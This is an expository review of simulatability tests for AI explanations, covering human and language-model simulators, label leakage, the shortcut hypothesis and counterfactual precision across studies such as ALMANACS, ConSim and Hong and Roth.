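Hase and Bansal describe cases in which explanations helped or failed to help students predict a model's output. The model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited sentence replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" most of the positive weight, which correctly suggested that the output would stay positive. With LIME or the prototype method, five of six responses were correct, up from three of six. In another case, the Anchor rule was that "bittersweet" makes the output positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave the students no information about the new output.

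The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness. On tabular data, the composite had the second-highest average rating but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

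### Letting people experiment with the model

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn how a classifier behaves. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let 173 crowd workers experiment with a BERT classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The workers read reviews and guessed which label the classifier would give each one. The classifier is right 89.8% of the time, but people can tell genuine reviews from fake ones with only about 60% accuracy, so they have few firm beliefs about the right answer to confuse with the model's output.

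After guessing, a worker had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident in its original output. Workers could not change the experience described in the review, but they could change its wording, for example by replacing "My husband and I" with "We". The classifier's output and confidence updated after each edit, as did the highlights during training. Each worker completed 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that there was less to remember. Test reviews had no highlights. Workers made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts on average.

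There were about 25 workers in each group. These are the results for BERT:

| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Test: confidence reduction (points) | Test: outputs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

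No explanation significantly improved the workers' predictions, which were little better than guessing. The same was true for a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression that adds up one weight per word. Workers who saw its weights predicted 54.5% of its outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study of property valuations, which found that people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

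The editing results are different. For the last two rows of the table, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and highlighted words according to its weights. One group also saw the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label. In the test phase, this group reduced BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The group that saw only the highlights reduced it by 5.0 points more, but that interval includes zero.

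The workers with the word list were much better than the others at manipulating BERT, but no better at predicting its outputs. Someone who has learned that "my" and "family" make BERT more likely to output "fake" can delete those words to lower its confidence in that label. But to predict the output, that person must also judge whether the rest of the review outweighs those words. People can therefore learn something about a model even when the simulatability gain is zero.

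The linear imitation is also a simulator. It matched BERT on 88.2% of about 13,700 hotel reviews, though that figure may be somewhat high because these appear to be the reviews it was trained on. Still, a model that only adds up word weights, trained on thousands of examples, apparently simulates BERT far better than people who have experimented with BERT for an hour and a half.

Larger samples make small effects easier to detect, but results can still differ between applications. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three real-world scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios, so a method that works in one application may need to be tested again in another.

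### Heatmaps, extracted words and sentences

For trained simulators, the way an experimenter writes a highlight into the input can change which explanation scores best. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation formats with ten human participants, all with a background in computational linguistics. They predicted the outputs of two BERT classifiers, one that labelled movie reviews as positive or negative and one that sorted news articles into four topics.

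The explanations came in four formats. A heatmap coloured each word according to its integrated-gradients score. Two formats, called verbalisations, turned the same scores into sentences. One filled a fixed template with the most important words or phrases, and the other was a freer explanation that GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote from the text and the scores. The fourth, used only for the reviews, was a set of extracted words. The table gives the percentage of outputs participants predicted correctly, for all texts and for those the classifier got wrong.

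| | Reviews: all | Reviews: errors | News: all | News: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 70.2 |
| Extracted words | 85.9 | 58.4 | – | – |
| Template sentences | 87.5 | 63.9 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5 sentences | 94.1 | 84.7 | 77.6 | 64.5 |

On reviews, the best and worst formats are 8 points apart overall and 26 points apart on the classifier's errors. On news, GPT-3.5's sentences rank first overall but last on the classifier's errors, though the overall differences are small enough to be chance. Feldhus and colleagues report no score for participants without explanations, so the formats can only be compared with each other, not with having no explanation.

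The formats also differ in content, which accounts for part of the spread. The extracted words came from a separate system, so they may differ from the words that integrated gradients would pick. The heatmap and the template sentences are easier to compare because both use the same scores, although the template omits most of them. The heatmap leads the template by 3.3 points on reviews and 0.3 on news. Each participant judged 340 explanations, which gives roughly 490 judgements for each combination of format and dataset. If all judgements were independent, a difference on reviews would need to reach about 4 points to be significant.

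GPT-3.5's sentences may have done well on reviews because they leaked the output. Participants saw the explanation while predicting, and Feldhus and colleagues had removed only the name of the predicted label and close synonyms. In one of the remaining sentences, certain words "are associated with positive emotions and experiences", which reveals the output when only two are possible. Leakage would also explain the 84.7% on the classifier's errors, where a participant who predicted the review's true sentiment would be wrong.

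The sentences were not always accurate either. In one, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Participants still rated GPT-3.5's explanations the most helpful and the easiest to understand on both datasets, even though their predictions on news were least accurate with those explanations. They found template sentences easier to understand than heatmaps on reviews (4.67 against 4.35 out of 7) but slightly harder on news (4.90 against 5.02).

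### Can a trained model replace a person?

Human experiments are expensive and often inconclusive, so a trained simulator that gave the same results as people would be useful. Hase and colleagues tested whether one does for leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which corrects the gain for explanations that reveal the output. Three of the researchers took the place of the T5 simulator on 600 examples from SNLI and CommonsenseQA, with explanations from people and from the separate rationalizing generator. For each example, one researcher predicted the output from the input, another from the explanation and the third from both, so nobody saw the same example twice.

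They agreed with T5 fairly well on which explanations leak, with a rank correlation of 0.53:

| | People: no leak | People: leak |
|---|---|---|
| T5: no leak | 127 | 87 |
| T5: leak | 45 | 341 |

Most of the disagreement concerns explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking. The researchers could infer the output from 87 of these 214, or 41%. This matters because the non-leaking group determines half of the LAS score.

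T5 and the researchers agreed less on whether an explanation corrects a prediction, makes it wrong or has no effect, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Only 50 of the 159 explanations that helped T5 also helped the researchers, and 23 of the 85 that misled T5 also misled them. Most of the others made no difference to the researchers, either because they could already predict the output from the input or because an explanation that misled T5 did not mislead them.

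Agreement on averages could be better than the correlation of 0.29 for single examples, because averaging would cancel out some of the noise. But researchers use LAS to compare methods, and Hase and colleagues do not report whether people would rank the methods in the same order. They could not have tested this for all the methods they compared, because their sample included only two sources of explanations.

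The researchers also found that people predict human labels better than T5 does, while T5 predicts model outputs better. The difference averages 12.83 percentage points. Training may explain part of it, because T5 had learned from many of the task model's outputs and the researchers had no training period. T5 and the generator also started from the same pretrained model, so T5 may pick up patterns in the generated explanations that people miss. A gain measured with a simulator closely related to the task model may therefore overstate how much the explanations would help a person.

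Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers, on a 1-to-5 scale. The ratings did not correlate well with LAS and were most closely related to whether the explanation leaked the output. Leaking explanations scored about 0.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 higher on SNLI. This is only weak evidence against LAS, because the workers rated how good an explanation seemed, and good explanations often leak. As in the student and verbalisation experiments, ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

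Sun and colleagues make a much stronger claim for trained simulators, that automated simulatability "correlates strongly with human studies". They give this as a reason why their comparison of highlights does not need human experiments. They cite Pruthi and colleagues, who did not find such a correlation.

The correlation of −0.72 between damage to human highlights and accuracy was measured with a BERT student, so it cannot show whether explanations that help the student also help a person.

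One experiment used people as simulators. Thirty crowd workers each saw 60 movie reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and predicted the classifier's output for the other 20. The classifier had misclassified half of the reviews. Workers were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME highlights, 69% after attention highlights, and 75% after random highlights. None of these differences is statistically significant. Attention scored below random highlights in this experiment, although it was the best of the seven methods for the BERT student.

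This experiment was too small to show that the automated ranking is wrong. Judging by the reported p-values, only a difference of roughly 8 to 15 points would have been significant, whereas attention highlights improved the BERT student's accuracy by about 2 points. But the experiment doesn't support a strong correlation either. Pruthi is also a joint first author of the hotel-review study, which discusses the same automated method and then states that, as far as its authors know, no automated metric "had been demonstrated" to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality.

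Sun and colleagues' results therefore show which highlights help BERT and BART simulators, but it is unknown whether the same highlights would help people. The LAS experiment is better evidence for using a model in place of a person, though it concerns free-text explanations, and the model and people agreed only modestly on which ones help.

A direct test would give people and trained simulators the same highlights for the same task model and compare the rankings. It would have to be large, because many of the gains that Sun and colleagues report are between 2 and 5 points, while Hase and Bansal's intervals were about ±9 points with around 200 responses per method. An interval shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 20 times as many, or 4,000 per method. Each of Hase and Bansal's tests produced about 55 responses, so the experimenters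 would need more than 70 participants per method, as well as more inputs.

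## Language models as simulators

A large language model can act as the simulator without further training. The experimenter writes a prompt that describes the task, lists some inputs with the task model's outputs, adds explanations of those outputs, and ends with new inputs whose outputs the language model must predict. A second prompt without the explanations provides the baseline.

The explanations accompany only the examples, as they did for the students of Pruthi and colleagues. Those students learned from hundreds or thousands of examples, whereas a prompt usually contains 10 or 20. The language model reads the explanations as text, so the experimenter doesn't have to build them into a training objective. The main difficulty with the method is that a language model can usually classify a film review or a biography before it has seen any examples.

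### ALMANACS

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tried to limit the role of prior knowledge by using yes-or-no questions that have no correct answer. They argue that if the questions were about calculus, a text that teaches calculus would help a simulator predict a competent model's answers, even though the text contained nothing about the model.

The questions cover 12 topics related to safety, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas, power seeking and sycophancy. Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks, and each blank can be filled with any of 15 phrases. The experimenters kept some phrases out of the training questions, so the test questions contain new phrases as well as new combinations. A simulator that only interpolates between familiar cases should do badly on the test questions.

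The task models were two small language models, Flan-Alpaca with 3 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7 billion. The output to predict is the probability $y$ that the task model answers "yes". The simulator, GPT-4, saw the 10 training questions most similar to the test question, with their outputs and explanations, and gave its own estimate $\tilde{y}$. The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

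$$y\ln\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

If the task model answers "yes" with probability 80% and GPT-4 predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.09, which is close to the average in the experiment.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual was a similar question to which the task model gave a clearly different answer. A rationale was the task model's own step-by-step account of its answer. The other two listed the 25 words or word pieces that scored highest on attention or integrated gradients.

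| Average divergence (lower is better) | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average training output | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

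No method reliably improved on GPT-4 without explanations. Some methods helped on single topics. For example, counterfactuals for Flan-Alpaca lowered the divergence on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15. Vicuna's rationales had the worst result, almost entirely because they raised the divergence on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27. Without that topic, they would do about as well as no explanations.

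To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the task model with a simple formula that weighted the five phrases, and wrote explanations they knew to be informative. A rough description of which blanks mattered most lowered the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. So GPT-4 can apply a good explanation to new cases. However, these explanations described the whole formula, while those from the four methods mostly described single answers, and GPT-4 may be worse at inferring a general rule from ten such explanations.

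Ten people also made predictions for Flan-Alpaca on five of the topics, after seeing the same examples as GPT-4. Averaged over the topics, no explanation clearly helped them either. This agreement only weakly supports using GPT-4 in place of people, since two noisy tests can easily both show no effect. On hiring decisions, rationales and highlighted words helped people but not GPT-4, whose divergence was already only 0.02 without them. Mills and colleagues conclude that the benchmark should supplement human predictors, not replace them.

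### ConSim

*ConSim* (2025) applies the test to concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier in terms of patterns in its internal vectors. An algorithm splits the vectors entering the classifier's last layer into a limited number of directions, called concepts. Each concept gets the five words that activate it most as a label, and a score for its importance to each class.

One of the datasets, BIOS, consists of short biographies, and the classifier has to name the person's profession. The fullest version of the prompt has these parts:

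| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of ten professions for each biography |
| Explanation of the whole classifier | "Dentist" depends on concept 12 (dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth) and concept 14 (patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india) |
| Examples | 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs |
| Explanations of the examples | The concepts that contributed to each output |
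| Test | 20 new biographies, with no outputs or explanations |

Concept 14 shows what a useful explanation could add. Anyone can guess that the word "dental" points to a dentist, but only someone who knows this classifier would expect Indian names and places to do the same. About half the biographies are ones the classifier gets wrong.

Language models are cheap enough for very large comparisons, with about 24,000 prompts to GPT-4o-mini costing around $7. With this simulator, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds each vector only by adding concepts, ranked first among the methods of extracting concepts. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving the simulator no explanation. With two versions of Gemini as simulators, NMF again ranked first and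 these two techniques ranked below it, though the middle of the order changed slightly.

Explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o-mini's score when the prompt used the real class names. *ConSim* attributes this to the simulator classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. *ConSim* therefore anonymised the classes, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". The simulator then had to work out what each class stood for from the examples or explanations, and explanations produced a clear gain.

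### Agreement with people

*ConSim* concedes that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. It relies on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which used seven language models in place of the participants in a study of explanations. The best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They agreed with people fully when predicting a system's output, and least when reporting their own confidence. This is encouraging for simulatability, but it is one study of two similar kinds of explanation.

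*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated the exercise with 14 models and five human studies. The models' rankings of explanations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the human results. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three items has a correlation of 0.5 or higher half the time, so the average is less impressive than it seems. Only one of the five studies, in which people learned to predict whether someone was over a blood-alcohol limit, resembles a simulatability test. The models probably knew the blood-alcohol formula, so Kenny and colleagues gave them invented data with meaningless variable names, which made their task different from the people's. The rankings from 13 of the 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking.

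### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues reused the protocol from ConSim, which Poché also led, to examine how much the simulators rely on explanations. They used six text-classification datasets and four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested concepts, LIME word attributions and rationales as explanations. A separate language model wrote the rationales, so there was little reason to expect them to contain information about the classifier's internal workings.

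They first reproduced the broad pattern of ConSim's ranking. Then they looked at the plainest prompt, which describes the task and names the classes but contains no examples, outputs or explanations. On several datasets, a simulator given only this prompt matched the task model's output more than 70% of the time.

The test sets make this surprising. If $a$ is the simulator's rate of agreement with the task model on inputs the task model gets right, and $b$ the rate on its errors, then with equal numbers of each

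$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

A simulator that always gives the correct label scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the task model's errors even if it also matches all of the model's correct answers ($a = 1$), and half of the errors if it matches 90% of the correct answers ($a = 0.9$). Yet the prompt contains no information about this task model.

This is probably because different models make the same mistakes. Some texts are ambiguous, and some labels in these datasets are probably wrong. If a biography describes a physician who also operates, and the dataset's label is "surgeon", two competent models may both answer "physician". Balancing correct outputs and errors helps detect a simulator that copies the dataset's labels, but not one that solves the task independently and makes the same mistakes as the task model.

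Explanations added little to these scores. The average score for Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 was between 0.64 and 0.68 with every prompt, and concepts generally raised it by one to three points. The table shows which explanations made a statistically significant difference. The first column compares prompts without examples, and the others compare prompts with 20 examples.

| Simulator | Concepts, whole classifier, no examples | Concepts, whole classifier | Concepts, whole classifier and each example | Word attributions | Rationales |
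|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | higher | higher | higher | higher | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | higher | – | higher | – | – |
| Phi-4 | higher | higher | higher | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | lower | lower | lower | lower |

With Llama, all five differences were negative and four were significant. Llama also agreed least with the task models, and Poché and colleagues suggest that it may be less capable. That is plausible, but a researcher who had used only Llama would have reported that explanations make predictions worse. Researchers who could exclude a simulator after seeing its results could also easily get the answer they wanted.

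The small gains make it hard to compare methods, which is what most researchers want the test for. Poché and colleagues ranked ten attribution methods with Qwen as the simulator. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

Poché and colleagues propose the shortcut hypothesis, that a simulator's predictions depend mainly on what it already knows about the task and that explanations change them only slightly. The clearest evidence comes from the IMDB film reviews. With no examples in the prompt, every simulator gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time, with or without explanations. The task model was wrong on half of these reviews, so the simulators matched its output on only about half.

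Across all datasets, any two prompts led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time. Examples and explanations therefore change some predictions, but the scores barely move, so most of the changes must cancel out or replace one wrong answer with another.

The content of the concepts also seems to matter little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while SVD produced a concept of scholarship and professors that counted against "dentist". Both sets of explanations led to an average score of 0.712, and a simulator that has already learned what dentists do doesn't need either set to predict the output.

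The gains were clearest on GoEmotions, where classes such as anger, annoyance and neutral are hard to tell apart and the simulator does worse on its own. This fits the hypothesis, but a harder task leaves more room for improvement whatever the cause.

The simulators might not have treated the task as predicting another model's output, since the standard prompt only has instructions to assign a class and doesn't mention another model. Poché and colleagues tried a version with instructions to reproduce a classifier's output even where the simulator would assign a different class. Scores generally fell, perhaps because the simulators tried to predict the classifier's errors and did so poorly.

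Simulators may be ignoring the explanations, but the explanations may also contain little that would help anyone. ALMANACS gives some support to the second possibility. Its questions have no correct answer that a simulator could predict without using the explanation, and GPT-4 could use explanations that were known to be informative, yet the four real methods still didn't help. Both causes could be at work in ConSim's protocol, and small gains alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

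### Hidden class names and a second shortcut

Anonymising the classes is meant to stop a simulator from solving the task directly. But if an explanation reveals what "Class_0" stands for, the simulator can solve the task directly again.

To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues created a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which every concept is the name of a class. When the prompt shows the real class names, the explanation for the output "surgeon" is just the concept "surgeon", and the average score differed by only 0.002 from the score with no explanation. When the prompt replaces the names with labels such as Class_0, the same explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon". The baseline then scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and beat every genuine concept method, by 0.022 over the sparse autoencoder and by more over the others.

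Withholding explanations at test time doesn't prevent this form of label leakage. Leakage-adjusted simulatability was designed for cases where an explanation gives away the output for a particular input. Here, the explanations instead reveal what the class names stand for, which helps with every test input.

The examples are a poor substitute for this key because half of them are errors. In a balanced set of film reviews with two classes, about half the positive reviews have the output Class_0 and half have Class_1, so the outputs barely indicate which class is which. Almost any explanation that mentions a class's subject is therefore valuable.

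The problem may affect ConSim's own ranking, since explanations helped only when the classes were anonymous. In ConSim's sample prompt, NMF's concepts include the profession's name for nine of the ten professions. The exception is "physician", whose concepts include "medicine" and "doctors". NMF might rank first partly because its concepts identify the classes so plainly. Poché and colleagues point out that removing the names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes.

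### The format of the prompt

The scores of BERT and BART simulators depend on how highlights are written into the input, and those of prompted language models similarly depend on the prompt's layout. ConSim's original prompt lists all the example texts, then all the concept contributions, then all the outputs. It marks importance with plus and minus signs and asks for 20 predictions at once. Poché and colleagues' revised prompt puts each example's text, output and explanation together, replaces the signs with words such as "supportive", and asks for one prediction at a time.

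With Qwen as the simulator, the revised prompt significantly raised scores for 8 of 10 prompt types and lowered them for one. The effect varied across datasets. The new format scored significantly higher in 26 of the 60 combinations of dataset and prompt type, and the old format in seven. Because all three changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered. ConSim had chosen the signs because they worked better than words or numbers in early trials, so the gain may come from the other two changes.

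Scores in the two formats correlated at 0.87, which Poché and colleagues take as a sign that the new format broadly preserves the original ranking. But the correlation covers configurations that also differ in dataset and prompt type. Some datasets are easier than others in any format, and this alone would produce a high correlation even if the explanation methods ranked differently in the two formats.

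The wording of the explanations matters too. In five of six prompt types, labels made of a concept's most activating words gave significantly higher scores than labels written by a language model. Similarly, highlighted sentences in a fixed template helped Hong and Roth's language-model judge, but the same evidence helped very little when another model rewrote it as fluent prose.

### Recommendations and limits

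Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the task model's errors in the test. If errors make up 80% of the inputs, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, leaving more room for explanations to improve the score. The simulator can still match some errors without explanations because it makes the same mistakes as the task model, so its score still needs to be compared with its score on a prompt without explanations.

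They also recommend adding classes-as-concepts or a similar leakage baseline whenever the class names are hidden. A method that can't beat this baseline may only be naming the classes. Researchers should use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones and report the results for each. They should repeat the experiment with enough random samples for stable estimates, and report the size of each gain as well as its significance. They should also choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

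The simulators in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not apply to larger models. The simulators had also probably seen the datasets in training, or could handle them anyway. A larger model might be better at following the instruction to imitate another classifier. But it would also be better at the task itself, which could make it more likely to take the shortcut.

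Kenny and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, since they tested 14 models, including much larger ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One test measured how well the models classified BIOS biographies with and without help from a classifier and its explanations. Accuracy without help was already so high that Kenny and colleagues moved the result to an appendix and based their main analysis on a table of personal data. They advise extra caution with text classification, the kind of task used in most of the simulatability experiments described so far.

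## Predicting answers to changed inputs

Label leakage is less of a problem in counterfactual simulation, because the explanation might give away the model's original output, but the simulator already has that output and must predict the one for a changed input. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Adding "so the answer is yes" to the explanation would give the simulator no new information. To predict the model's answer to "Can penguins fly?", the simulator has to work out what the explanation implies about penguins.

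Other leaks remain possible. If the model usually gives the same answer to both questions, a simulator can score well by repeating the original answer. The explanation may also contain facts that answer the new question directly.

Hase and Bansal's students predicted classifiers' outputs for edited inputs in 2020. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, extended the test to explanations that language models write in ordinary language. (This is a different team from the one that designed REV.)

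### Precision and generality

The task model first answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model reads the explanation and writes six or ten new questions whose answers a reader could probably infer from it. A simulator then infers the task model's answer to each new question, or abstains. Finally, the task model answers the new questions.

Chen and colleagues framed the simulator's task as logical entailment to make it less subjective. The simulator should answer only if the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer, though it can use common knowledge to fill gaps. For example, it should infer a "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" from "Omnivores can use chopsticks", because pigs are omnivores. It should abstain if the explanation is only "Omnivores can eat meat". Some cases are still debatable. Annotators disagreed on whether an explanation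 comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" The explanation shows how to answer such questions but doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

Precision is the share of inferred answers that match the task model's actual answers. With $C^*$ for the new questions on which the simulator did not abstain, $h_e(x')$ for the inferred answer and $o_{x'}$ for the actual one,

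$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

Generality measures how varied these questions are. It is one minus their average similarity $\alpha$ over all pairs:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

In the eagle example, suppose the new questions ask whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The simulator infers "yes" for the three birds and abstains on bats. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is 1/3. The two "no" answers are correct, but they lower the explanation's score because a model that gives them is not applying the rule that all birds can fly.

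One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures is the share of words that two questions have in common, ignoring very common words such as "can". "Penguins fly" and "sparrows fly" share one word out of three, as does every other pair here, so generality is 2/3. If the explanation had been "Birds of prey can fly" and the new questions had been about hawks, falcons and owls, precision would probably be perfect and generality would still be 2/3, although the questions cover a much narrower range. A second measure, which compares sentence vectors, might detect the difference.

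Unlike a simulatability gain, precision has no baseline without explanations. A simulator that knows only that the model answered "yes" for eagles would probably guess "yes" for sparrows too, but a correct guess still counts toward the explanation's precision. The new questions also depend on the explanation, so different explanations are tested on different questions. A cautious explanation may lead to easy questions and a high score.

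### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues first circulated the study in 2023, so its results describe models of that time. The task models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and chose the better of two replies to online posts from the Stanford Human Preference dataset. They wrote their explanations either before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it. The simulators were people for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 for the preference data.

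| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferences | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise by about 6 points. One might expect reasoning written before the answer to reveal more about how the model reached it, but the order made little difference. On average, explanations written first scored 1.2 points lower on StrategyQA and 1.3 higher on preferences. (The paper's text gives these directions the other way round from its table.)

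Every question has two possible answers, so random guessing would give a precision of 50%, and a precision of about 80% still leaves many wrong predictions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. When annotators wrote their own explanations and then answered new questions based on them, precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples.

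To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least detect explanations that support an answer the model did not give.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. Across the four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision had a correlation of only 0.012. Raters agreed with each other much more than that (0.388), so noise in the ratings can't explain the result. Noise in precision might have lowered the correlation, though. Simulators abstained on about four in ten of the new StrategyQA questions, which left around six per explanation, so a single answer changes precision by about 17 points. Still, the result fits other experiments in which ratings were a poor guide to usefulness, and Chen and colleagues warn that training models to please human raters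 may not make their explanations more precise.

Precision had almost no correlation with generality either. It was higher on the preference data than on StrategyQA (89.0% against 79.8%), even though the models were less accurate on the preference data. This is weak evidence that easier tasks don't lead to better explanations, because the simulators also differed between the two datasets. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the preference data people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.296 between GPT-4 and people and 0.265 between people.

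### Summaries and medical advice

Because nobody can predict a summary word for word, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into small pieces of information and checks whether they appear in the new output. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, and a new article contains both, its summary should include both. Precision is the share of these pieces that appear in the summary, counting only articles that contain all of them.

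For medical advice, the pieces that describe the patient, such as frequent sneezing for over three months, must appear in the new question, and the pieces that give suggestions should appear in the new answer. The table shows precision for explanations written before and after the output. Students annotated the first row, and GPT-4 Turbo annotated the others.

| Precision | News, before | News, after | Medical, before | Medical, after |
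|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Explanations of news summaries were more precise than explanations of medical advice for every model. They were also more general, scoring about 0.5 to 0.7 compared with 0.2. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill such as summarising better than they can describe decisions that depend on stored knowledge.

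The design probably exaggerates this difference. The news prompts required abstract explanations without details of the article, while the medical advice prompts required the patient's details and specific recommendations. That alone would make the news explanations more general. It would also make them easy to satisfy, because almost any news summary includes the key event. A reader could predict this without an explanation, but the study has no baseline of predictions made without one.

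Medical precision may be too low for a different reason. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who has chest pain during exercise and then adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement. The new question still contains every original symptom, so it counts as a fair test, but good advice would now focus on the supplement. If the model sensibly drops its original suggestions, precision falls.

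To rule out a fault in the method, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation along with the new questions, and precision rose to 1.00. This shows that the annotators could recognise the pieces when they were present, but not that the model should have given the same advice in the changed case. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. Only 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained all the required details, compared with 74 of 76 news articles.

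### Seven ways to change a question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations fixed and varied the new questions. They also measured prediction without explanations, so their scores are gains. Three sets of StrategyQA follow-ups came from language models, which wrote them from the original question and answer. Four others came from more controlled edits, based on ideas from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning:

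- A presupposition flip changes a condition. The original question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the new one supposes that someone has modified them to the right size, shape and weight.
- Contextualisation adds a relevant fact, as in "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"
- Lexical substitution replaces a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
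- Scalar adjustment changes the strength of a word, such as "all birds" to "some birds".

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4.1 also predicted them as a model judge. The judge's results in the table are for explanations written before the answer, while the volunteers saw some written before it and some written after.

| Follow-up questions | GPT-4's answer changes | People, without → with | Judge's gain (points) | Judge's gain, half credit for abstaining |
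|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% → 54% | 20.5 | 10.1 |
| By GPT-4 | 53% | 46% → 47% | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| By Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% → 58% | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| Presupposition flip | 53% | 36% → 40% | 18.6 | 6.5 |
| Contextualisation | 35% | 76% → 82% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lexical substitution | 40% | 76% → 80% | 15.1 | 7.9 |
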